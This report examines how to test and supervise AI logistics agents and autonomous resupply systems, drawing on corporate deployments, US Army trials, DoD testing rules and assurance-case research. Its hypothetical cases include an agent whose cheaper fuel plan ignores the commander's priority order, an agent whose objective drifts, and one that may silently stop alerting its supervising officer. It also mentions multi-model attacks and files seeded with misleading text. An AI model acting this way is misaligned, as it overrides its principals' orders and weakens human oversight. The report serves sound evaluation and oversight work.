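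The first figure covers only part of the planners' work. If analysis took 10 hours of a 40-hour week, a 40 per cent cut would save four hours, or a tenth of the week. The second figure is ambiguous. If half the plans used to be that accurate, a rise of 22 per cent would bring the share to 61 per cent, while a rise of 22 percentage points would bring it to 72 per cent. A sales plan can also be partly self-fulfilling, because a retailer that buys 1,000 computers can't sell 1,200.

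The baseline for stock fulfilment was JD.com's own earlier performance. Qi and colleagues mention no control group and give neither the length of the trial nor the number of plans. Suppose fulfilment rose from 90 to 92.5 per cent in the departments that used the assistant. If it also rose from 90 to 92 per cent in similar departments that didn't, because suppliers had become more reliable, the assistant could account for only half a percentage point. JD.com could have measured the assistant's effect by introducing it in randomly chosen departments a few months before the others. The paper shows that a large retailer could use such an assistant, but not how much of the improvement it caused.

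Alibaba has gone further in handing over decisions. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, as of October 2025, managed replenishment for every product on the company's Tmall site, covering more than a million product-warehouse combinations. The system is a neural network trained by trial and error on past demand, not a language model, and its developers built in the idea of a stock target to discourage obvious blunders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports three field measurements comparing its effect with that of the system it replaced. This comparison is more informative than JD.com's because it measures the new system against an identified alternative.

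### Simulated cost, expert agreement and live results

Even retailers find it hard to price a stockout because, as Xie and colleagues explain, nobody can observe how many customers would have bought the missing product. Alibaba therefore judges its system by the share of days that end with a product out of stock and by how long goods sit in the warehouse. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, also reports stockouts and turnover alongside cost. These measures don't require a price for a lost sale, but someone still has to decide how many extra days in the warehouse are acceptable to prevent one stockout. The stockout rate also counts a shortage of one item the same as a shortage of a thousand.

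Testers who measure cost in a simulation can rerun the same week with a different agent and see what changes. Experts who judge one decision at a time can't see its later effects. In the worked Beer Game, the distributor's customer suddenly orders 20 cases instead of 4. A panel that looked only at that week might well accept an order of 36, and it might accept every other order in the table. The waste appears only when someone runs the whole chain. If the brigade's agent and its panel both respond to shortages in this way, they will agree with each other while the depots swing between empty and full.

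Experts are more useful for considerations that nobody has quantified. They may know that a battalion must have fuel before an attack, or that a commander has promised a tired transport platoon a night's rest. Live results in principle reflect these considerations, along with the breakdowns and bad reports that a simulation leaves out. But a unit can't rerun the same week to see what its own staff would have achieved without the agent, and if the agent fails, a real battalion runs short of supplies.

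Conflicts among the three kinds of evidence are worth investigating. If an agent's plan costs less in simulation but falls outside the acceptable set, the panel may be ordering more than necessary, or the cost calculation may have left something out.

### A cheaper plan that breaks the commander's order

Suppose the constructed brigade has three tankers for the night, each holding 2,500 gallons. The northern battalion needs 5,000 gallons and the southern one needs 10,000. A tanker can make two trips south before dawn but only one trip north, because the northern road is so long. The commander's order puts the northern battalion first. A simulation gives a one-point penalty for every 1,000 gallons that either battalion is short.

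| Plan | North receives | South receives | Total shortage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logisticians: two tankers north, one south | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Agent: one tanker north, two south | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The agent halves the human logisticians' cost by leaving the most important battalion with half its fuel. The calculation is correct, and the agent has delivered more fuel in total, but the cost function doesn't include the commander's order. A test that reported only costs would therefore rank the agent above the logisticians, even though a reviewer who checked the plan against the written policy would reject it at once.

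The brigade could penalize shortages in the north more heavily. At three points per 1,000 gallons, the agent's plan would receive 7.5 penalty points and the logisticians' plan would still receive 5. But the agent would still leave the north 1,000 gallons short if that reduced the south's shortage by more than 3,000 gallons. If the commander means that the north comes first whatever happens to the south, the policy needs a hard limit on northern shortages rather than a larger penalty.

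Changing the score may not change the agent's decisions either. If it reads "shortages in the north count triple", it might respond as little as Gemini 3 Flash did and send the same tankers as before. The brigade should run the scenario with the priority reversed and check whether the agent reassigns the second tanker.

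## Army resupply trials with soldiers from operating units

In 2026 the US Army gave two kinds of resupply technology to soldiers in the field. In Hawaii in November, soldiers tried unmanned vehicles that carry supplies over rough ground. In Colorado in May, a division used Enterprise Readiness, software that predicts what units will need and automates some of their resupply. Both count as autonomous logistics, but they can fail in different ways, since a vehicle may get stuck on a hill and the software may send the wrong load.

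### Six companies in Hawaii

The Army's Global Tactical Edge Acquisition Directorate, which finds and buys new equipment for overseas commands, helped organise the Hawaii trial as a competition. The Army's launch notice, *G-TEAD USARPAC ACE 27-01* (Hepburn, 2026), asked companies for a four-page paper and a five-minute video about an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that could deliver supplies autonomously. Up to 15 finalists would go to Hawaii.

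MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that six unnamed companies had equipment in the trial, which ran in Honolulu from 4 to 13 November. In August the Army had chosen six vendors for a separate programme of resupply vehicles (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*), but these are not necessarily the same six.

The Hawaii trial covered ground vehicles and the systems that control them. One vehicle was a Polaris four-wheeler with autonomous navigation. Such vehicles could carry ammunition, water, food or a casualty. The Army is especially interested in using them to carry casualties because moving one wounded soldier can require four others.

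Colonel Christopher Hill, who heads the directorate, said the Army selects companies based on technical evaluations, cost, ease of production, the companies' pitches and soldiers' feedback, and that soldiers' feedback counts most in deciding which companies advance. The Army may award up to six prototype agreements. MeriTalk reported that each could be worth up to $2 million, but Hepburn gave $2 million as the total. If all six companies receive agreements, soldiers' feedback will not have eliminated any of them at this stage. After an operational assessment, the Army may buy from one, two or three of them.

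### What soldiers can judge

Evaluators in Hawaii found some systems not mobile enough for the terrain and others too top-heavy to stay stable. Some soldiers preferred engines that burn JP-8, a military jet fuel, until batteries improve, although engine noise is also a problem.

Soldiers are the best judges of many practical questions about a resupply vehicle. They can tell whether they can strap down water cans in the dark, whether a stretcher fits, and whether the controls distract them from watching the treeline. But they can't easily tell how close the vehicle came to tipping over on runs when it stayed upright.

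That takes a measurement. On a smooth side slope, a vehicle starts to tip when

tan(slope angle) = half the distance between the left and right wheels / height of the centre of gravity.

For example, a 600-kilogram vehicle with wheels 1.2 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.6 metres high would tip at 45 degrees when empty. If soldiers loaded 300 kilograms of ammunition centred 1.5 metres above the ground, the combined centre of gravity would rise to 0.9 metres and the vehicle would tip at about 34 degrees, or at a smaller angle if it hit a rock. Soldiers who watched the loaded vehicle cross a 30-degree slope might reasonably call it stable, but engineers testing it on a tilting platform would find that it had been only about 4 degrees from tipping.

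Other faults show up only over many runs. A vehicle that completes ten runs without rolling over could still have a true rollover rate as high as 26 per cent, by the formula the constructed brigade used for its routine cases. To bring that bound below 5 per cent, the testers would need 59 runs without a rollover, over varied ground rather than along one trail.

The order of the trials can also distort soldiers' comparisons. If every squad tries the six vehicles in the same order, each squad will be tired by the last one but will have had practice on the first five. The testers can vary the order between squads. They can also have the soldiers write down their ratings before they talk to each other.

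Trials in Hawaii can't show how a vehicle will perform elsewhere. Colonel Jeremy Schunke of U.S. Army Pacific mentioned the difficulty of keeping batteries working in Arctic cold, which can't be observed in Hawaii. Another officer, Colonel Shermoan Daiyan, said that a system that struggles in Hawaii's jungle might still be useful in Europe. The reverse is also possible, so a command in Europe that wants to buy a vehicle because it did well in Hawaii should first test it on its own roads.

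### Forty-five days of changes

The companies have roughly 45 days to improve their systems, using feedback from soldiers and the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Defense Daily's *Army’s G-TEAD Launches Autonomous Sustainment Sprint For USARPAC* reported before the event that the directorate planned the operational assessment for January and hoped to deliver equipment by early March.

The Army will assess the systems in missions that it designs with the unit. A trial of medical sensors in Poland in May 2026, which the same directorate helped to run, gives some idea of what a unit can contribute. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes how medical and cavalry units designed and ran a complete mass-casualty scenario. Medics attached the sensors at the point of injury, and the casualties then moved through successive treatment points. The medics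 knew how many people would handle a casualty after the sensor was attached, which a manufacturer would not need to know to show that the sensor reads a pulse.

The 45 days also weaken the evidence, because the soldiers rated the vehicles in November and the vehicles will have changed by January. A correction can cause a new fault, as the brigade found when it amended its policy. For example, moving a heavy battery lower to stop a vehicle tipping may reduce its ground clearance and leave it stuck on rocks it used to cross. The assessment should therefore repeat the November tasks as well as add new ones.

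Some of the new missions should stay hidden from the companies. The Army may ask the companies to leave their equipment with the unit, where they and the soldiers would improve it together. This is a good way to find faults, but by January the engineers may know the unit's trails, and the soldiers will have learned to work around the vehicle's weaknesses. The test would be fairer with a squad that has never used the vehicle, on a trail none of the engineers have seen.

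### Enterprise Readiness at Ivy Mass

The company Air, formerly called Govini, makes the software Enterprise Readiness. According to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz, it uses agentic AI to forecast fuel and ammunition needs from battlefield activity, and it automates resupply. It also manages replacements for people and equipment, casualty reports and medical evacuations. The software is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's effort to put a division's data and applications on one shared system.

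ExecutiveBiz does not specify whether "automates resupply" means that the software drafts a request for an officer to approve or that it sends the request itself. The software would be a logistics agent in the strict sense only if it sends the request itself.

The 4th Infantry Division used the software in Ivy Mass, its exercise in Colorado in May. The Army's account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), describes a demanding test of the whole network. Two brigades, supported by a third, manoeuvred against a live opposing force, and a red team attacked them with cyber and electronic warfare. Commanders made more use of AI tools, including some for "predictive sustainment". The account does not mention Air, though, or report how accurate the predictions were. The goals it lists are faster decisions, less mental strain on soldiers and systems that keep working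 under attack, and none of them concerns the quality of supply decisions.

The exercise could have provided some of that evidence with little extra work. Tanks burn real fuel in an exercise, so the staff could save the software's forecast each morning and compare it with the fuel that the trucks had pumped by evening. If the software forecast 20,000 gallons and the division used 25,000, the forecast was 20 per cent too low. The staff should also score two other forecasts for the same days: its own, and one that repeats the previous day's consumption. Ammunition forecasts are harder to check because nobody fires live rounds at the opposing force and consumption depends on the rules of the exercise.

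The trial would be most informative while the red team was jamming the network, because it could show whether the software warns users when stock reports stop arriving or silently keeps forecasting from old figures. The division could save the data the software had during the jamming and turn them into reference scenarios.

### From days to minutes

According to ExecutiveBiz, Air claims that Enterprise Readiness reduces division-level planning cycles from days to minutes. Bailey and Walker give no figure for logistics planning, and IC News' *Air to continue supporting Army NGC2*, which relays the company's 29 June announcement, does not include the claim.

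Reducing the planning cycle to minutes could mean different things, depending on what counts as the cycle. Suppose a division takes 48 hours to plan its resupply and spends 30 of them waiting for reports, 12 in meetings and approvals, and six on calculations. Software that does the calculations in five minutes would still leave a cycle of about 42 hours. To reduce the whole cycle to minutes, the software would have to replace the reports with automatic data and eliminate nearly all the meetings and approvals, which would leave officers little time to catch a bad plan.

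The U.S. Army's *When Seconds Count* makes a more specific claim about different software, which helps keep aircraft out of the path of artillery fire. It reports that this task used to take a well-trained team more than 45 minutes and now takes less than five. A similar claim for logistics would name the supply problem, report how long the division's own planners needed to solve it, and compare the quality of their plan with the software's.

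### Project Convergence Capstone 6

Air also announced that it would take part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, from the military's public affairs service DVIDS, reported that about 10,000 participants were experimenting with more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* that the participants included parts of the division's sustainment brigade.

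A board of senior officers chose the technologies, based largely on gaps the Army had found in its own capabilities, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. According to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, a team of more than 100 people simulated additional friendly and enemy forces and worked with the regiment that played the enemy on the ground. Because the vendors did not set these conditions, the exercise is more credible than a demonstration that a company designs for its own product.

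A free-running exercise is a poor substitute for reference scenarios, because nobody can replay a decision with a different plan. With more than 90 new things in use at once, it would also be hard to tell whether a fuel shortage came from the forecast, the radios or the trucks.

On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized". He later reported a 60 per cent increase in the volume of fires and a processing time of under four minutes per target. Neither account gives supply results or mentions Enterprise Readiness, so it is unclear whether the software was even used as planned.

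The Army moved quickly with NGC2 and by September was delivering it to another formation (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October it chose Air as one of nine companies that will share $93.6 million over a year to build applications for the system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army may have logistics data that it has not published. Without that data, a brigade can infer from the contract only that the Army expects the software to be useful, which is little help in deciding whether to let it dispatch trucks unsupervised.

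### How much the Army has published

The constructed brigade's procedure suggests four questions about trials like these.

| Question | Vehicles in Hawaii | Enterprise Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scenarios? | For November, not public. For the assessment, the Army and the unit together | The Army ran both exercises, but the supply problems in them are not public |
| Did experts record their answers first? | Not public | Not public |
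| Did anyone classify the disagreements? | Officials named some faults, but no classification is public | Not public |
| Did the testers hold anything out? | Not public | Not public |

These gaps prevent another unit from relying on the results, but they don't show that the testing was poor, because the Army may have done more than it has announced.

The second question matters less for the vehicles. A tester doesn't need to ask an expert what he would have done to check whether a vehicle can carry, say, 150 kilograms up a 20-degree slope. But the software decides who gets fuel when there is not enough, and physical measurements can't show whether it decided well.

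### Feedback, demonstrations and validation

The Army calls much of this work "validation". *Bridging the Modernization Gap* (Hepburn, 2026) uses the word for the directorate's soldier-led events, in which soldiers use the equipment and give the companies feedback. The defence publisher Janes reported in advance that Capstone 6 would be a division-scale "validation" of NGC2. Operational validation, in the sense of showing that a system is fit for a specific use, requires more than soldiers' opinions or a successful exercise.

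*Redefining Logistics* (Jones, 2025), an Army account, describes a demonstration in Hawaii in which controllers in Rhode Island, more than 5,000 miles away, guided an unmanned boat towards port with an unmanned ground vehicle on board. An operator in Arizona then drove the vehicle ashore and delivered its load to a nearby Humvee. This was good evidence that people can control a delivery from that distance, but one delivery can't show how often the connection would fail. Soldiers had also planned the boats' missions in advance, so the demonstration didn't test whether the boats could identify who needed supplies.

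Suppose a resupply agent sends one battalion 2,000 gallons more fuel than it needs every day. The battalion's soldiers will probably rate the agent highly because they never run short, and a demonstration with them will go smoothly. The fault will show up only if someone compares deliveries with needs across the whole brigade and finds the other battalion that went without. Validation has to include that comparison, using limits the unit set beforehand and enough cases to give a meaningful failure rate.

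Still, there is a good argument for the Army's approach. Hepburn says that threats change faster than the traditional system can validate its requirements, and that promising technology often stalls before it reaches a unit. It is better to learn that a vehicle is top-heavy in ten days in Hawaii than after years of development. A major in the 4th Infantry Division told Bailey and Walker that working side by side with the companies had significantly reduced the time needed to fix problems. This approach also doesn't rule out a stricter test later.

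Much of the data for such a test could come from the period when companies leave their equipment with a unit, if the soldiers log every trip they attempt, including those they abandon or finish by hand. Without a complete log, soldiers could still think well of a vehicle that fails on one trip in five, if they mainly remember the loads they did not have to carry.

A division could collect similar evidence about software during an exercise. Each evening, a logistics officer in each of two brigades would write down acceptable plans for fuel, ammunition and water and hand them to a clerk before anyone opened the software's plan. Ten days would produce 60 comparisons, though not all would be independent. The division could sort every discrepancy while the people involved still remembered what they had known that evening.

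## US rules for operational testing and their limits for AI agents

Pentagon policy requires operational testing of the systems the department buys, and evidence that a division collects during an exercise does not replace that testing. The rules for AI are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) issued in December 2024. A brigade could copy much of the manual, but it does not apply to generative AI and so does not cover a logistics agent built on a language model.

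### Which logistics software the manual covers

The manual is one of five that accompany *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the instruction applies to systems the department acquires through any of its pathways. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until the department has mature procedures for testing them.

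| Software the department might acquire | Does the manual apply? |
|---|---|
| A forecaster trained on past fuel consumption | Yes |
| A truck scheduler with fixed rules that sends orders by itself | Probably, as an autonomous system |
| A replenishment system trained by trial and error, like Alibaba's | No |
| A language-model agent that allocates trucks | No |

One product can combine several of these. For example, an agent might take its forecast from the first kind of software and use a language model to decide who gets the fuel. The manual tells testers to consider each model and their combined results, but gives them no procedure for testing the language model. It also tells them to plan for hallucinations, although it excludes generative AI, where hallucinations are mainly a problem.

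Despite the exclusion, a language-model agent that the department acquires is still subject to testing under the general instruction, and testers can use the parts of the manual that fit. A tool that a brigade's own programmer wrote may fall outside both the instruction and the manual.

In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual with its original date and no changes, so the department had not yet extended the manual to generative AI.

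### What testers must do

The manual mixes requirements with advice. Broadly, "must" and "will" mark what testers have to do, while "should" and "may" leave room for judgment.

The manual's data requirements resemble the constructed brigade's practice. Developers and testers share one test dataset so they measure the model the same way. Testers also keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that shares no cases with the other datasets. It has to represent real operations, include new conditions, and allow for wrong inputs, such as a company reporting more fuel than it can hold. The brigade's held-out scenarios serve the same purpose, but the manual also calls for the independent dataset to grow over time.

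Testers must evaluate the people and the system together. They assess how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something nobody intended, how much work it can handle, and whether users can predict and interpret its actions. They must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the brigade, this would mean testing the duty officer as well as the agent, with the ordinary users and realistic conditions that the general instruction requires. Simulation can supply conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage.

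Before the test, the programme has to produce a model card, a short document describing what the model can do, where it fails and how well it has performed. A card for the brigade's agent might state that nobody has tested it on routes longer than six hours.

Testing continues after the system enters service. The program manager, who runs the acquisition, must decide in advance what will trigger a new test. The test plan must list the measures to repeat when the system gets new sensors or data, or when the threat changes. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. But the manual sets no thresholds, so each program decides how large a change must be to trigger a new test.

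Contracts are another difficulty. Under the manual, testers should help negotiate access to training data and the model's internal parameters, but a brigade that rents a commercial language model may not get access to either.

DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists two guidebooks from early 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on software released in frequent small updates. Both are advisory and cover developmental rather than operational testing. Richard and colleagues, citing a 2025 publication from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, write that current monitoring detects changes in data better than changes in an agent's behaviour.

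### Who tests, who evaluates and who decides

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Arrange access to data and set the triggers for retesting | The program manager |
| Run the operational test, evaluate the results and report on them | The operational test agency (for the Army, the Army Test and Evaluation Command) |
| Review test plans for programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list | DOT&E |
| Decide whether the programme goes ahead | The milestone decision authority, an acquisition official |
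| Decide whether a unit will use the agent, and for what | The unit's commander, within the limits the department has approved |

The last two decisions also depend on cost, schedule and military need. An official might field an agent with known faults because the alternative is worse, and the testers' job is to make sure the official knows about the faults.

The manual gives no formal role to a panel from the deploying unit. It requires the planning team to include specialists in AI and data, but logisticians could contribute just as much. They can write scenarios for the independent dataset, act as the typical users, and repeat the comparison after a change. The manual directs test agencies to use all relevant data, so a brigade has good reason to send its results to the agency.

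The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies require continuing input from users. A similar rule for logistics software would strengthen the standing of user panels.

### A study of the rules for buying software

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether official guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software, tells programme offices what to do.

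The researchers followed two invented programmes through the planning phase. One used AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets. The other calculated fuel-efficient flight plans by fixed rules. The second programme was a control, to separate problems specific to AI from guidance that was vague for both. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

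The guidance for the targeting programme was explicit only on testing, and partial on data, cybersecurity, upkeep and human oversight. The rules on upkeep, for instance, call for monitoring but do not define how far performance may fall before someone must retrain the model or approve it again. Lugo and Davis warn that a team might therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update. The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. A conventional truck scheduler resembles the flight planner, while a language-model agent raises most of the targeting programme's problems.

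One person assigned all the ratings because only one of the two authors had worked in defence acquisition. The authors therefore could not measure agreement between raters, and another specialist might have rated some of the partial guidance as explicit or absent. The study also covers only planning, so it does not show what happens when real programmes follow the guidance.

Its list of documents, compiled in November 2025, omits both the general instruction on operational testing and Manual 5000.101. Including the manual, which requires program managers to set triggers for retesting, might have improved the rating for upkeep. Including it would have made less difference for a language-model agent, because the manual excludes such agents.

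### Faster adoption and the capacity to test

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues report that the announcement promised rigorous testing and oversight. If the project uses language models, as most current agents do, its testers will work without the manual's procedures.

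Spending on AI has also grown quickly. Lugo and Davis report that the department requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and put $13.4 billion into a portfolio for AI and autonomy in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second includes drones and other autonomous vehicles.

A May 2025 directive reorganised the office that oversees operational testing. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes the directive's aims as more agility, less bureaucratic friction and a focus on the office's statutory duties. GAO wants testers to take part earlier, when a programme is still planning what to buy. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

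Fielding a tool before it is tested is easier to justify for a vehicle that soldiers can watch and stop than for software whose mistakes look like ordinary decisions. Supporters of early fielding can reasonably argue that a tool helps nobody while it awaits testing, and that soldiers will find faults the testers missed. But soldiers may use such software for months without noticing that one battalion always gets its fuel last.

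The manual requires testers to automate as much as possible, and a computer can rerun the brigade's 120 scenarios overnight. But the panel would still need about 48 hours to judge 80 new cases. To speed up testing without weakening it, the Pentagon has to give experienced logisticians time to judge cases, as well as buy software.

### The argument between a test and its conclusion

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system, made up of a claim, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects them. The brigade might claim that its agent will rarely make a serious mistake with fuel over the next year. Its evidence is a run of 80 routine scenarios without a serious failure. The argument is that those scenarios were a random sample of ordinary decisions, that next year will resemble last year, and that the agent in service will behave like the one tested.

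Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and examined what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

| Assumption | How a resupply agent might break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can describe its range of behaviour | It combines deliveries in a way nobody considered |
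| Testers know its inputs in advance | It chooses which reports to read |
| Its connections to other systems stay the same | The division links it to a new database |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small early difference changes the rest of the plan |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | It remembers last month's deliveries |
| Its objective stays fixed | It starts to value saved truck hours above prompt delivery |
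| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Another agent wants the same trucks |
| A person can supervise it | It produces plans faster than an officer can read them |

The researchers inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, supported by about a dozen interviews. They did not test any military system and had no access to classified programmes, which may have solved some of the problems.

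In the reference scenarios, the agent and the panel receive the same record, but in service the agent may search the brigade's files itself. Suppose testers change the weather from dry to wet, and the agent responds by opening the road log, where it finds an old closure notice. If it then picks a different route, the testers can't tell whether the rain or the notice caused the change. They can find out by recording everything the agent opens and replaying the run without the notice.

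The brigade should therefore run some scenarios in which the agent searches freely, and plant misleading text in a few of the files, as in Sahoo's test of how agents interpret instructions.

An agent with memory can change its behavior without a software update. Suppose the northern battalion's supply officer overreports fuel several times, and the agent learns to subtract a fifth from his figures. When his successor correctly reports 4,500 gallons, the agent assumes 3,600, which is below the safety level of 4,000, and calls the duty officer unnecessarily. Nobody thinks to retest the agent because its version number has not changed since the test.

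Wiping the memory every night would prevent this, but the agent would also forget useful facts about roads and drivers. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, and giving the copy and the live agent the same sample of live inputs. If their decisions differ, the brigade can look for the memory that caused the difference.

Long and colleagues' Beer Game experiments showed that small differences between runs can grow over time, so the brigade needs to know the agent's normal range before it can recognise a real change. Suppose the unchanged agent matches the panel in 100 to 106 of the 120 scenarios on a single pass. An updated version that matches in 103 appears just as good, but it may have started failing scenarios that the old one always passed. The brigade should therefore compare results scenario by scenario.

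**Other agents.** Two agents can make plans that are each sensible but can't both be carried out. The resupply agent might assign a tanker to leave at 22:00 while a maintenance agent books the same tanker for repairs at 21:00. Testing either agent alone would miss this conflict. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's unsafe requests, but the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together, but it involved a deliberate attack, so its figures don't predict how often logistics agents will clash.

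### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe to run the brigade's resupply". They propose ten narrower claims that they think evidence could support as the methods mature.

One possible conclusion is that the agent is fit for a limited role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. The brigade could similarly limit its agent to fuel, rations and water for its four battalions, on routes of up to six hours. War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic, because an enemy may deliberately create conditions the brigade did not list.

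Other claims concern the agent's actions. Testers can try to show that they would recognise an unsafe plan from its steps even if the result looks good. They can also show that a separate program enforces the hard limits, as the brigade's panel recommended, but nobody can write a program that enforces "use good judgment about priorities".

The claims about stability are that testers can distinguish a real change from normal variation, trace its cause, and correct it in time. Correction is difficult because it is complete only when it has reached every record that could influence a decision. For example, if engineers lower a bridge's rating from 40 to 24 tons, the agent's map may show the new figure while a summary it wrote last week still recommends the bridge for loaded tankers, and another agent may have a copy of that summary.

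The other four claims are about teams of agents, including whether testers can trace a failure to the agent that started it. Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

### When the evidence expires

Because an agent and its surroundings can change, the brigade should give the test results an expiry date. Permission to use the agent then lapses unless someone renews it. The brigade should also list the events that end permission early or restrict it until the panel repeats part of the test.

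| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a vendor's update | Any decision may be different | The whole scenario set and new held-out scenarios |
| A new tool or data source | The agent can see or do more than before | The whole set, with extra scenarios for the tool |
| An amended policy | A new rule may affect unrelated cases | The whole set, several times |
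| A new theatre | The old routine cases no longer represent ordinary days | A new sample of routine cases, with local experts |
| A new commander or logistics staff | Priorities may change, and new officers may not know the agent's weaknesses | A review of the acceptable sets, and a test of how well the officers supervise the agent |
| Another agent that shares the trucks | The two plans may conflict | Whole days with both agents running |

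Some changes are too small to need a full test. Richard and colleagues point to American rules for medical devices, which let a manufacturer agree in advance on a limited range of modifications. The brigade could similarly allow its staff to add a newly opened road to the agent's map if the road's travel times fall within the tested range and somebody has checked its weight limits.

The brigade also needs a trigger for unannounced changes. In the routine scenarios, the agent had to call the duty officer in 9 cases out of 80. Fuel, rations and water account for about 23 decisions a week. If the same proportion of these decisions requires a call, and the decisions are independent, the chance of a fortnight without any calls is about 0.4 per cent ((71/80)^46). A fortnight without calls is therefore a reason to check whether the agent has stopped calling when it should, though the cause may be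 harmless, such as two weeks of good weather. The right threshold is uncertain, and Richard and colleagues call this kind of calibration a primary unresolved issue.

### From observing to limited authority

Richard and colleagues mention staged fielding but do not say what the stages are. The constructed brigade could use four stages, and the second would be the approvals its panel recommended.

1. **Observing.** The agent receives live data and writes plans that nobody carries out. The staff plan as usual, and the panel compares the results each evening. This reveals problems with real reports, but not the effects of the agent's own decisions, because every truck is where the staff sent it.
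2. **Recommending.** An officer approves, changes or rejects each plan. The panel judges the 80 fresh cases at this stage. At 23 decisions a week they would take about three and a half weeks, though a month of summer deliveries would reveal little about ice.
3. **Acting after a delay.** The agent schedules routine deliveries, and an officer has 30 minutes to cancel each order before the drivers receive it.
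4. **Acting alone within limits.** The agent sends fuel, rations and water without approval if the roads are open, the stock reports are recent and no battalion will fall below its safety level. It asks about everything else.

The commander approves each step separately. The agent goes back to the second stage after a serious failure and to the first stage when it moves to a new theatre. The staff should also plan one day a week by hand, because they can't take over from the agent if they have forgotten how.

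### What a high approval rate means

During the second stage, officers will probably approve more of the agent's plans over time. Suppose they approve 85 out of 100 in the first month and 98 out of 100 in the third. The agent may have improved, so that only two plans in the third month were bad, or it may still have produced 15 bad plans, of which the officers noticed only two.

Richard and colleagues recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons. This helps, but it misses bad plans that nobody rejected. To look for those, the brigade can pick, say, one case out of ten and have an officer write down an answer before seeing the agent's plan. A panel member then checks the approved plans in that sample.

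The brigade could also mix 20 faulty plans in with the real ones over several months, with a clerk ready to stop any that an officer approves. Catching 18 would mean the officers are still reading carefully, while catching only five would mean their approval is mostly routine. Officers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so a good result may somewhat overstate how carefully they normally read.

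Some of the faulty plans should arrive at the busiest times. An officer with 23 plans a week can study each one, but an officer who gets 30 in an hour during an attack has two minutes for each. If officers miss most of the faults under that pressure, the brigade could require approval only for plans that could leave a battalion without fuel.
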